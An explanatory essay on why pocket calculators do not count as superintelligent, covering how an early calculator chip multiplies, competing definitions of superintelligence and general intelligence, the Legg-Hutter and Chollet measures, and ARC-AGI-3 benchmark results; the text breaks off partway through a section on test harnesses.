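# Why calculators are not superintelligent, and what the singularity adds to computing speed

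## What are calculators, superintelligence and the singularity?

A calculator is a machine that does arithmetic on the numbers a person gives it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The singularity is a hypothetical period of runaway technological change that such an intellect would drive. People often discuss the three together because machines beat humans at arithmetic long ago and computers have kept getting faster. But arithmetic is only one domain, so outperforming humans at it does not make a calculator superintelligent, and faster computing alone would not necessarily bring the singularity.

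The first of those conclusions follows from a loose definition. If "superintelligent" meant only "better than any human at something", a pocket calculator would qualify. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page sceptical of predictions about advanced AI, makes this point and adds that dogs would qualify too, because they are good at catching drug smugglers. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote a passage in which Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word "superintelligence" familiar, lists calculators alongside chess programs and bats, which interpret sonar better than people do. Hardly anyone takes this to mean that bats are superintelligent, so the word must mean more than being better than humans at one task.

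### One multiplication, from the keys to the display

*Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes* reconstructs, instruction by instruction, a Texas Instruments chip that ran pocket calculators in the mid-1970s. The chip can add, subtract and shift a row of digits left or right, but it has no instruction for multiplying. It runs about 4,000 instructions a second, and its entire program fits into 320 words of permanent memory. *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, from the same website, describes a closely related chip that had a different program but multiplied in the same way. The article works through 23 × 34 as an example.

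Suppose a user presses 2, 3, ×, 3, 4 and =. The chip repeatedly sends a signal along a series of lines, one after another, and each of the keys from 1 to 9 connects to the line with its own number. While the user holds down the 2, the program counts lines until the signal gets through, and the count is the digit. The program also pauses briefly so that a jittery contact does not register as two presses. The digit then goes into a register, a small store for one row of digits, as four binary digits (0010 for 2, 0011 for 3). Engineers call this binary-coded decimal. Each decimal digit is encoded separately, so 23 becomes 0010 0011, whereas a modern computer would normally store it as 10111.

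Pressing × switches on a few single-bit markers, called flags, which record that a multiplication is pending. When the user enters 34 and presses =, the program starts its multiplication routine.

The right-hand digit of 23 is 3, so the chip adds 34 three times and gets 34, then 68, then 102. The last of these additions involves carrying. In the units column, 8 and 4 make 12, so the chip writes 2 and carries 1 to the tens. In the tens column, 6, 3 and the carried 1 make 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1 to the hundreds. The 2 in 23 stands for twenty, so the chip shifts 34 one place to the left to make 340, then adds that twice to get 442 and then 782. The shift makes the method practical because it takes almost no computation and reduces the number of additions from twenty-three to five.

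A final routine tidies the result and places the decimal point. The chip lights the display one digit at a time and leaves leading zeros blank, so the user sees 782. A modern processor works in pure binary and has a dedicated multiplication circuit. That circuit still forms partial products, shifts them into place and adds them with carries, much as children do in long multiplication.

### The parts of the work that stay with the user

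Suppose somebody wants to know whether 800 guests will fit in a hall with 23 rows of 34 seats. They have to care about the guests, see that the question calls for multiplication, check that all the rows are the same length, and type the right numbers. When the calculator shows 782, they have to read it as a count of seats, notice that it is 18 short, and decide whether to hire chairs or find another hall. The calculator would do the same five additions for 23 boxes of 34 tiles.

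The user also has to judge whether the answer is any good. The Sinclair calculator is an example. In 1974 the entrepreneur Clive Sinclair and the programmer Nigel Searle took a chip with barely enough memory for basic arithmetic and, in a few days, wrote a program that also gave it sines, logarithms and other scientific functions. They made room by giving up accuracy and leaving out checks. The angle whose cosine is 0.0005 is about 1.57 radians, but *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack* reports that the machine runs for 1 minute 48 seconds and then displays 0. The manual set limits on what users should enter, but the program didn't enforce them. There was also no space for the constant π, so the company printed it on the case for users to type in.

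Later calculators are far more reliable, and some warn the user about an impossible operation. They still cannot detect that the user typed 23 instead of 32, because they have no information about the hall or its guests.

### A champion against an ordinary processor

Calculators are far faster than people at arithmetic. Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)* lists Aaryan Shukla, an Indian teenager who multiplied ten such pairs in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds in Dubai on 6 December 2024, or about 15.5 seconds per product.

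Shukla is himself much faster than ordinary people. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses as its baseline for hand calculation a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. On the same day in Dubai, Shukla also multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers in his head in 51.69 seconds, or roughly 5 seconds each, which is about fifteen times as fast as Nordhaus's baseline.

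The Texas Instruments chip is a poor comparison for the record holder because it keeps only nine digits, and the product of two eight-digit numbers has 15 or 16. An ordinary desktop processor can hold the whole product. uops.info's *IMUL (R64, R64)*, a page of timings for a single processor instruction, lists one 64-bit multiplication at 3 clock cycles on AMD's Zen 5, a recent processor design. AMD lists a six-core desktop chip of this design with a base speed of 3.8 billion cycles a second. Three cycles take about 0.8 billionths of a second, which makes the processor roughly 20 billion times as fast as the record holder. One core can also start up to three multiplications in every cycle, so it could in principle finish around 11 billion products a second if none depends on the result of another.

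These figures exclude the time it takes to enter the numbers and get the answer out, which is nearly all of the time for a person at a keypad. Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025) opens with the remark that Shukla could probably do the sums faster than a reader could type them into a calculator. This seems doubtful for the eight-digit problems, because each takes 18 key presses and most people can manage that in 15 seconds. It is much more believable for the five-digit ones, which would require 12 presses in 5 seconds. So the chip's 20-billion-fold speed advantage can shrink to almost nothing when a person has to enter the problems one at a time.

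The same article mentions that Shukla reads mystery stories, plays cricket and travels, and it quotes him trying to explain what goes on in his mind when he calculates. The multiplication circuit is 20 billion times faster than he is at multiplying, but he is better at everything else.

### What the main terms mean

A calculator is a narrow system, one that performs well, perhaps far better than humans, at one or a few tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the examples of a chess program that could not find its way to city hall and a self-driving car that could not make a legal chess move even with the board in view of its cameras. Some authors use "savant" for a system that is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others.

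General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations, including unfamiliar ones. It comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that apes presumably have it too, even though they are bad at some human tasks, such as spelling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches a human across most cognitive tasks.

A superintelligence performs better than an AGI and covers more domains than a calculator. The usual definition, from Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AI Myths calls calculators a form of "narrow superintelligence", which is a contradiction in terms under this definition.

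Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to rank all systems on a single scale from narrow to superintelligent, as these terms suggest. Such a ranking would require listing every kind of task, deciding how much each one counts, and combining the scores, and equally reasonable schemes might give the same system quite different scores. They expect AI to go on combining superhuman strengths with odd failures, and they consider this much likelier than a machine that outdoes people at virtually everything. If they are right, the borders between these categories are blurry and no system may ever qualify as superintelligent. Calculators would still count as narrow, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure, and a machine that only does arithmetic is narrower still.

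Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part. Nordhaus measures a closely related quantity, the number of standard computations a machine can do per second, and estimates that computers had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. Such a figure measures how much calculation a machine can do, not how many kinds of problems it can handle, which depends on what the calculation is for.

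Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI helps to make a better AI, which is then better at making the next one. By contrast, the Sinclair calculator's chip gained its new abilities because two people wrote a new program for it. The improved calculator could not write the next program, so further progress still depended on people.

The singularity, in the broad sense, is runaway technological change driven by superhuman intelligence, after which human affairs cannot be predicted. In mathematics, the word has the stricter sense of a point at which a quantity becomes infinite.

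### Two questions that people tend to run together

The calculator puzzle is about ability, or how many kinds of task a system must master, and by how wide a margin, before it counts as superintelligent. The singularity concerns a process, so we need to ask whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner and whether people are still needed to keep the process going.

Superintelligence and the singularity have been linked at least since 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off what he called an intelligence explosion. Whether it would do so depends on how hard it is to design better machines, so Good's conclusion could be false even if somebody built exactly the machine he described. Engineers might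 reach superintelligence after decades of ordinary research and then find that each further improvement is harder than the last, for the machine as well as for them, so that no runaway change follows.

The process could also begin before any AI system is superintelligent. Systems that were good at programming and running experiments might speed up AI research, and so help produce better successors, while still failing at many things any adult can do. An observer could measure that acceleration without first deciding whether any of the systems were superintelligent. The acceleration might eventually produce a superintelligence, or it might stop well before that.

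A calculator can do only arithmetic, and it cannot improve itself. Its maker fixed the program in the chip by placing a transistor for every zero and leaving one out for every one, so no sequence of key presses can change it. These limits are separate, because being able to rewrite its program would not make the calculator good at anything besides arithmetic, and learning a thousand other subjects would not make it able to design its successor.

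## How do definitions of superintelligence exclude calculators?

All the main definitions of superintelligence require breadth, so a calculator fails them all because it can do only one kind of task. The definitions differ in how much breadth they require, whether a system has to beat individuals or organisations, and whether the result is a number or a judgement. These differences hardly matter for a calculator, but they matter much more for the general AI models of 2026, which write software and prove theorems but do not beat people at everything. This section tries each definition on four systems: a calculator, a chess program, a current general model, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids.

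### Bostrom's "virtually all domains"

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform humans by a wide margin and to do so across virtually all domains of interest. A calculator easily meets the first requirement in arithmetic. Bostrom acknowledges this in the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, and he expects software to overtake people at more and more specific tasks. But he distinguishes all such cases from machines with "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". A calculator can do the multiplication for someone who has to seat 800 guests, but it can't do the rest of the job.

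So Bostrom's definition excludes calculators only because they lack breadth. In *AI as IA*, a book chapter on using AI to augment human thinking, Erler and Müller (2025) quote his further remark that the definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it has conscious experience. A machine that greatly outperformed people in virtually every domain would therefore qualify even if it worked like a calculator inside.

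The word "virtually" allows for a few gaps. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) has a diagram of 20 imaginary domains, in which a superintelligence beats humans in 17 and a narrow system beats them in two. Nobody has set a limit on the number of gaps allowed, but on any ordinary list of domains, a calculator, a chess program and AlphaFold would each beat people in about one.

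Current general models do far better than a calculator. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might come after human-level AI, describes them as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. If so, they also fall short of Bostrom's definition, though the reason is less obvious than it is for a calculator.

### A grid that puts calculators at Level 0

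*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turns the two requirements into the rows and columns of a grid. Each row is a level of performance. An "emerging" system equals an unskilled human or does slightly better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Above the "emerging" level, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a program counts as competent at writing English only if it writes at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

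The grid's columns divide systems by generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Artificial superintelligence is in the cell for systems that are both "superhuman" and "general", which in the September 2025 version Morris and colleagues still mark as not yet achieved.

"Levels of AGI" classifies Stockfish, a leading chess program, and AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI. It places Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level lower. Calculator software is at Level 0, "No AI", along with compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions.

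"No AI" is an odd category for a calculator, since no human can beat it at arithmetic. On performance alone, it belongs beside Stockfish. Another Google DeepMind publication, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), mentions floating-point arithmetic as a very narrow domain in which computers have long outperformed people. The first of Morris and colleagues' six principles is that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it, yet the "No AI" category seems to be based on mechanism. Even that criterion is hard to apply consistently. The grid lists SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that rearranged imaginary blocks in response to typed English, as emerging narrow AI, although it followed hand-written rules just as a calculator does.

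Perhaps Morris and colleagues mean that the user supplies all the thinking. This would fit their other Level 0 example, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that distributes small jobs to people online. But even if they moved the calculator up to the superhuman row, it would not count as superintelligent, because it would still be in the narrow column.

The grid's treatment of general models is more dated. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "emerging AGI" because these models wrote short essays and simple code competently but were weak at mathematics and unreliable about facts. Models that find new proofs are no longer weak at mathematics. But the rating depends on how a system does on most tasks, so excellent mathematics alone would not raise it. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 revision kept the "emerging" label. He adds that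 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, which implies that he did not think it had arrived.

Morris and colleagues did not write a test to settle such cases. They left open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass, although they expected the share to be very high. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, begins to fill this gap by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Until researchers agree on a test, it is a matter of judgement exactly where a 2026 model belongs in the general column.

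### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, not just every individual, on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge of 2010. The superintelligence must reliably do better than this group in roughly a tenth of the time or less.

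The definition specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard of "better than humans" keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could build a superintelligence, have it solve the problem, and count the solution as a human achievement. Experts who start with 2010 technology and have only ten years could not do this.

The experts of 2010 have computers, which has a consequence for calculators that Genewein and colleagues do not discuss. A pocket calculator beats a person with pencil and paper, but it would lose badly to an organisation with its own data centres on any large job of arithmetic, so by this standard it is not superhuman even in its own domain. A chess program would face a team that could consult other chess programs, though a current one would probably still win. AlphaFold's opponents could measure the protein's shape in a laboratory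 instead of predicting it, which might take them months or years. Genewein and colleagues don't need these details, because they rule out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo for being superhuman in only one domain.

They also mention that by 2026 one general model had written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and another had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The experts of 2010 could certainly have translated the program, but more slowly. Nobody knows whether they would have found the same proofs. A model might therefore meet the standard on particular problems in mathematics or software, but the definition requires it to do so in virtually every domain of human activity.

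Genewein and colleagues considered an even stricter standard, under which a superintelligence working alone would have to do as well as the same system working with a large group of people. They decided against it, partly because it might be much harder to meet and partly because people would still have to steer the system towards results they found worthwhile. A calculator would fall far short of this standard because it does nothing until somebody presses a key.

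### Turning breadth into a number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, had already proposed a way to measure breadth in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they started from some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they expressed this as a formula:

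$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the person, animal or machine under test, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the rewards determine what counts as the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a limit. The sign $\sum$ means that one adds up the results from all of them.
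- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) sets the limit at one, so a value near 0 means failure and a value near 1 means almost complete success.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, defines as the length of the shortest program that computes it on some chosen reference computer.

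The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

Researchers can only approximate this test, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure can compute $K$. But a toy version with four environments is enough to show how a calculator scores. Suppose the environments are A, B, C and arithmetic, and their shortest programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, respectively. These programs are one, two, three and three bits long, so the environments' weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one.

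If a calculator scores a perfect 1 for arithmetic and 0 for everything else, its overall score is 1/8 × 1, or 0.125. A person who scores 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.7 for everything else gets 1/8 × 0.6 plus 7/8 × 0.7, or 0.6875, which is more than five times as high. The calculator's score is generous, because Legg and Hutter's definition applies to systems that pursue goals, and somebody would have to turn the questions into key presses.

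A faster chip would not raise the calculator's score of 0.125. The calculator already has the maximum score for arithmetic, and faster arithmetic does not raise its scores in A, B or C. For the same reason, it gets no extra credit for being 20 billion times as fast as the record holder for mental multiplication.

The calculator can come out ahead only if the weights change. If arithmetic has weight $w$ and the other environments share the rest, the calculator scores $w$ and the person scores $0.6w + 0.7(1-w)$, which simplifies to $0.7 - 0.1w$. The calculator wins when $1.1w > 0.7$, which means arithmetic must have more than about 64% of the total weight. If the person could not do arithmetic at all, arithmetic would still need more than 41% of the weight for the calculator to win.

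### Who decides the weights?

Legg and Hutter's formula does not by itself rule out giving arithmetic 64% of the weight. The weights follow from the lengths of programs, and the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Hibbard proved that, for any environment, there is a reference computer that makes the score depend almost entirely on that environment. Someone who wanted calculators to score highest could choose a computer on which the arithmetic test is an extremely short program and everything else is a long one. Hibbard mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the simplest possible reference computer, which would prevent such rigging, although that rule is also a choice.

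*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes a different criticism of the weights. The formula gives a very high weight to the simplest problems, meaning those that a short program can produce, which are not necessarily easy or unimportant. A program that sets sums and checks the answers can be quite short, whereas one that simulated an office full of people would be enormous, so the formula would weight arithmetic far above running the office. Even with this advantage, a calculator would earn little or nothing in nearly all of the many other short programs, such as small mazes and simple games.

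Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to ranking all minds on a single scale is more general because it applies to every set of weights. They also doubt that the human list of important tasks has special authority. People can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea. People would do poorly on a test made up of the tasks dolphins favour.

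Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that there is no natural quantity of general intelligence that could determine the weights. IQ tests may work as a shortcut in humans, because people who are good at the puzzles may also tend to be good at other things, but that correlation holds at best within one species. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept this as evidence that the models have a person's other abilities.

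This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank all minds, but it does much less to help the case for the calculator. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people. A scheme that gives arithmetic 64% of the weight, or even 41%, is not a plausible measure of general intelligence. They also mention that a scorer might combine results so that total failure at important tasks drags down the whole score, instead of simply adding the results up. Multiplying the four toy scores together, for example, would give the calculator zero whatever the weights.

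Definitions of superintelligence are harder to apply to a system that is good at many things and poor at a few. The last row of this table shows an invented general model that does better than the person in three of the four environments but clearly worse in A.

| | A | B | C | Arithmetic | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
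| Person | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6875 | 0.675 |
| Uneven general model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6625 | 0.8 |

The person is slightly ahead of the model with the original weights, but the model is well ahead with equal weights. Both sets of weights are reasonable, and nobody can choose between them neutrally, yet the choice determines whether the person or the model ranks higher. The calculator comes last with either set. Real general models resemble the bottom row, which is why informed people disagree about them but not about calculators.

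Bostrom's definition partly avoids the objection, because a system that beats people in virtually every domain counts as superintelligent without an overall score. But the definition still depends on how we divide the world into domains. If someone counted adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing as four domains, and then did the same for numbers of every length, a calculator would excel in hundreds of domains. Nobody would accept this list, but people do disagree about whether, say, software engineering is one domain or thirty, and the answer could affect whether a 2026 model beats people in most domains or only in some.

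Genewein and colleagues seem comfortable with some vagueness. They use Legg and Hutter's measure as theoretical background without calculating any scores, and they suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of present and future human interest. They also accept that real systems' abilities may be uneven, or "jagged". For their purposes, the gap between AGI and superintelligence only has to be large, so its exact borders matter little.

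### Savants and narrow superintelligences

Sotos uses a separate term, "savant", for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains. He gives a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor as examples, and puts both in the same category although he notes that they differ greatly in complexity.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose paper Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, applies the word "savant" mainly to chatbots, which are fairly general systems that combine superhuman abilities with clear deficits. She contrasts them with programs that excel at chess or Go, whose intelligence she describes as "calculator-like". She warns that AI may never become just like a human before it becomes superhuman. She calls both savants and superintelligences "hyperintelligent", so a system could have that label without being better than people at nearly everything.

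"Savant syndrome" describes people who have a cognitive or developmental disability together with an extraordinary skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that many autistic people object to the stereotype behind the term.

Other writers keep the word "superintelligence" but qualify it. Erler and Müller speak of "domain-specific" or narrow superintelligence, a category they trace to Bostrom. Their examples include Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. They also imagine an AI adviser that is superhuman at moral reasoning without being an AGI. The AI Myths web page likewise calls calculators a narrow superintelligence. Sotos rejects the term because it is wordier than "savant" and corrupts the older definition of superintelligence.

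Much of this is a dispute about labels, and someone who always says "narrow superintelligence" will mislead nobody. The risk is that people drop "narrow" and apply claims about superintelligence to machines they don't fit. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for instance, does not apply to a machine that is better than people only at arithmetic or chess. A reader told that narrow superintelligence has existed for decades, and that superintelligence would transform the world, could easily conclude that the second claim has already proved false. "Narrow system" or "savant" is therefore the safer term for a calculator.

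### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Some writers call today's AI superintelligent without qualification. In his 2026 essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* (Noahpinion, republished by Asia Times), the economics writer Noah Smith observes that a hundred years ago people would have counted calculating speed and memory as part of intelligence. When computers far surpassed everyone at both, people decided that these abilities were too narrow to count and reserved the word "intelligence" for things like language and reasoning.

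Language models then brought machines to roughly the human level in language, concepts and pattern recognition. Smith's main point is that computers kept their old abilities. A system with roughly human reasoning and a computer's speed and memory can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no person can do. In his view, a calculator's kind of ability is one ingredient of superintelligence, and language models have now added the missing one, roughly human reasoning. He thinks AI may never become much better than thoughtful people at tasks such as choosing a restaurant, because people may already be close to the best possible.

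He admits that AI is still worse than people at some things, but argues that human abilities are uneven too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and his rabbit hears better than he does, yet nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence.

The comparison is a good defence of the claim that today's AI is intelligent, or even generally intelligent. It doesn't show that AI exceeds people in virtually all domains, and Smith doesn't say it does. His standard seems to be broad ability at around the human level plus abilities that no human has. That would still exclude calculators, which have no breadth, but it is much lower than Bostrom's standard. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, so they would class much of what Smith calls superintelligence as ordinary AGI. One reader similarly argued in the Noahpinion comments that "superintelligence"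 does not normally cover a jagged system that is well below the human level at many common-sense tasks.

Smith does have a point about breadth. No human is an expert in medicine, law, physics and forty languages, so a system that equalled the relevant expert in each would be beyond any individual. Genewein and colleagues agree that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI as they define it and their much more demanding standard for superintelligence. A calculator differs from such a system because it outperforms humans only at arithmetic.

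In another Noahpinion essay, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who also thinks superintelligence has arrived and calls it "kind of incremental". If he is right, superintelligence may matter less than Good and Bostrom supposed, but it seems more likely that he means something less capable than they did, because he and Smith appear to use a much lower standard.

People also disagree about whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold than superintelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they think that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist, provided that one makes fair comparisons and does not treat human intelligence as the only kind. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival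 have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success at individual tasks, however impressive, is not general intelligence, and that such claims depend on redefining what AGI has historically meant. Even if Chen and colleagues are right about AGI, that would not make current models superintelligent.

### Has somebody moved the goalposts?

Smith's history of the word "intelligence" suggests that calculators may not count because people stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. AI Myths calls this the AI effect and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a similar quip by John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence. They also cite Bostrom on chess, which people regarded as a high point of human intellect until machines mastered it.

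The AI effect is probably real, and Morris and colleagues' "No AI" label for calculators may be an example of it. An adding machine that impressed people in the seventeenth century is now in the same row as compilers, while newer programs that also follow fixed rules are in the rows for AI. If the argument that calculators are not superintelligent depended on this label, it would be fair to call it moving the goalposts.

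But the requirement of breadth is older than that and isn't tied to the word "superintelligence." In 1965, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Electronic computers had been beating people at arithmetic for about twenty years by then, and Good, who had worked with Turing, knew this. Breadth was part of his original definition, written before the pocket calculator was invented, and not something he added later to disqualify a machine that had met an earlier one.

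Calculators did change what people take skill at arithmetic to indicate. People who can multiply eight-digit numbers mentally can usually also follow an argument or learn a new game, so it is reasonable to treat the first ability as evidence of the others. Calculators showed that a machine can have the first without the others, and chess programs later showed the same for skill at chess. Giving arithmetic less weight after this discovery corrects a mistake about evidence, much as a doctor stops relying on a symptom that turns out to occur without the disease.

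The charge is harder to dismiss when the system is general. Suppose a critic names a task that AI would need real intelligence to perform, a model performs it, and the critic then names another. Each change might be a sensible correction, but if the critic always makes one, no system could ever prove the critic wrong. It helps to check whether the critic stated the requirement before any system met it, as Good did, and whether people would pass the same test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, warn against dismissing a system for a single bizarre error, since humans fall for optical illusions and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

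Genewein and colleagues fix the comparison at 2010 technology so that their standard will not rise every time people get better tools. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team required a superintelligence to outperform every individual. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, required it to outperform tens of thousands of experts. Legg co-authored both papers. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say that they set the bar high to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. A calculator fails both standards, but a general model could one day pass the 2023 standard and fail the 2026 one, and people would then argue about whether it was superintelligent.

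## Does it matter that a calculator neither learns nor understands?

Calculators are not superintelligent because they are narrow, whether or not they learn or understand. A calculator that learned better and better ways to multiply would still be narrow, and so would one that fully understood multiplication. People sometimes also argue that a calculator never learns and does not understand the numbers it works with. The first claim is plainly true of a pocket calculator, but the second is more controversial than it looks, because the philosopher Larry Hauser has argued in some detail that his own calculator thinks.

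### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that we should judge intelligence by learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Priors are whatever the system starts out with, whether evolution or a programmer supplied it. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalizing is harder the more a new situation differs from earlier ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure as a ratio, which in simplified form is:

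$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{speed of acquiring new skills}}{\text{experience} + \text{knowledge} + \text{built-in structure}}$$

Suppose two people who know equally little about cards take up the same game. One plays well after 10 games and the other after 1,000. Someone who tested only their final skill might rate them equal, but Chollet would say the first had shown far more intelligence.

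Chollet does not measure skill itself because a designer can produce skill without intelligence. With unlimited priors or practice, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to cope with anything new. A calculator is an extreme case. Its skill came from the engineers who built the multiplication routine into the chip, and it multiplies the same way the thousandth time as the first. The numerator of Chollet's fraction is therefore zero, so the calculator scores zero on his measure, compared with 0.125 for its perfect arithmetic in the toy version of Legg and Hutter's.

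This seems too strict to cover everything people mean by intelligence. An elderly doctor who has become slow to learn new techniques may still make brilliant diagnoses, and few people would call her unintelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether such a broad notion reduces entirely to it.

Do we need Chollet's measure to exclude calculators? Learning is not enough to make a system superintelligent. AlphaZero learned its board games by playing against itself but is still a narrow system, and a thermostat that learns when a family gets up is even narrower.

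A superintelligence would almost certainly have to learn, but the requirement of breadth already implies this. Many domains that matter to people, such as scientific research or starting a new job, consist largely of learning, and Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks of a general system. A machine that could not learn would fail in many domains, however much its designers had built in. Chollet's measure also supports this connection, since an efficient learner can pick up a wider range of skills.

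### Games without instructions

Chollet's idea is the basis of a series of tests called ARC-AGI, which the organisation ARC Prize runs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, a set of simple-looking games that the player has never seen. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try things to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a series of moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player has to lengthen, shorten and rotate parts of a mechanism.

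The games require only what psychologists call core knowledge, basic notions such as objects and counting, so being well read gives no advantage. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games, and about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, tried them before the launch. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and it scores AI systems partly on how many actions they need compared with that baseline. The action count measures how much experience of a game the player needed, so a program that tries every possible move until something works may eventually win but will score poorly.

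A pocket calculator can't take this test. Even if someone connected one to a game and translated every scene into numbers, it couldn't explore, and nothing that happened in one turn would change how it responded in the next.

The best AI model did not do much better when the test came out in March 2026, scoring 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on a coding test, but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score.

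### Two scores for one model

Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%. Both figures are genuine, but they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test, shows it each scene and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game, but the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

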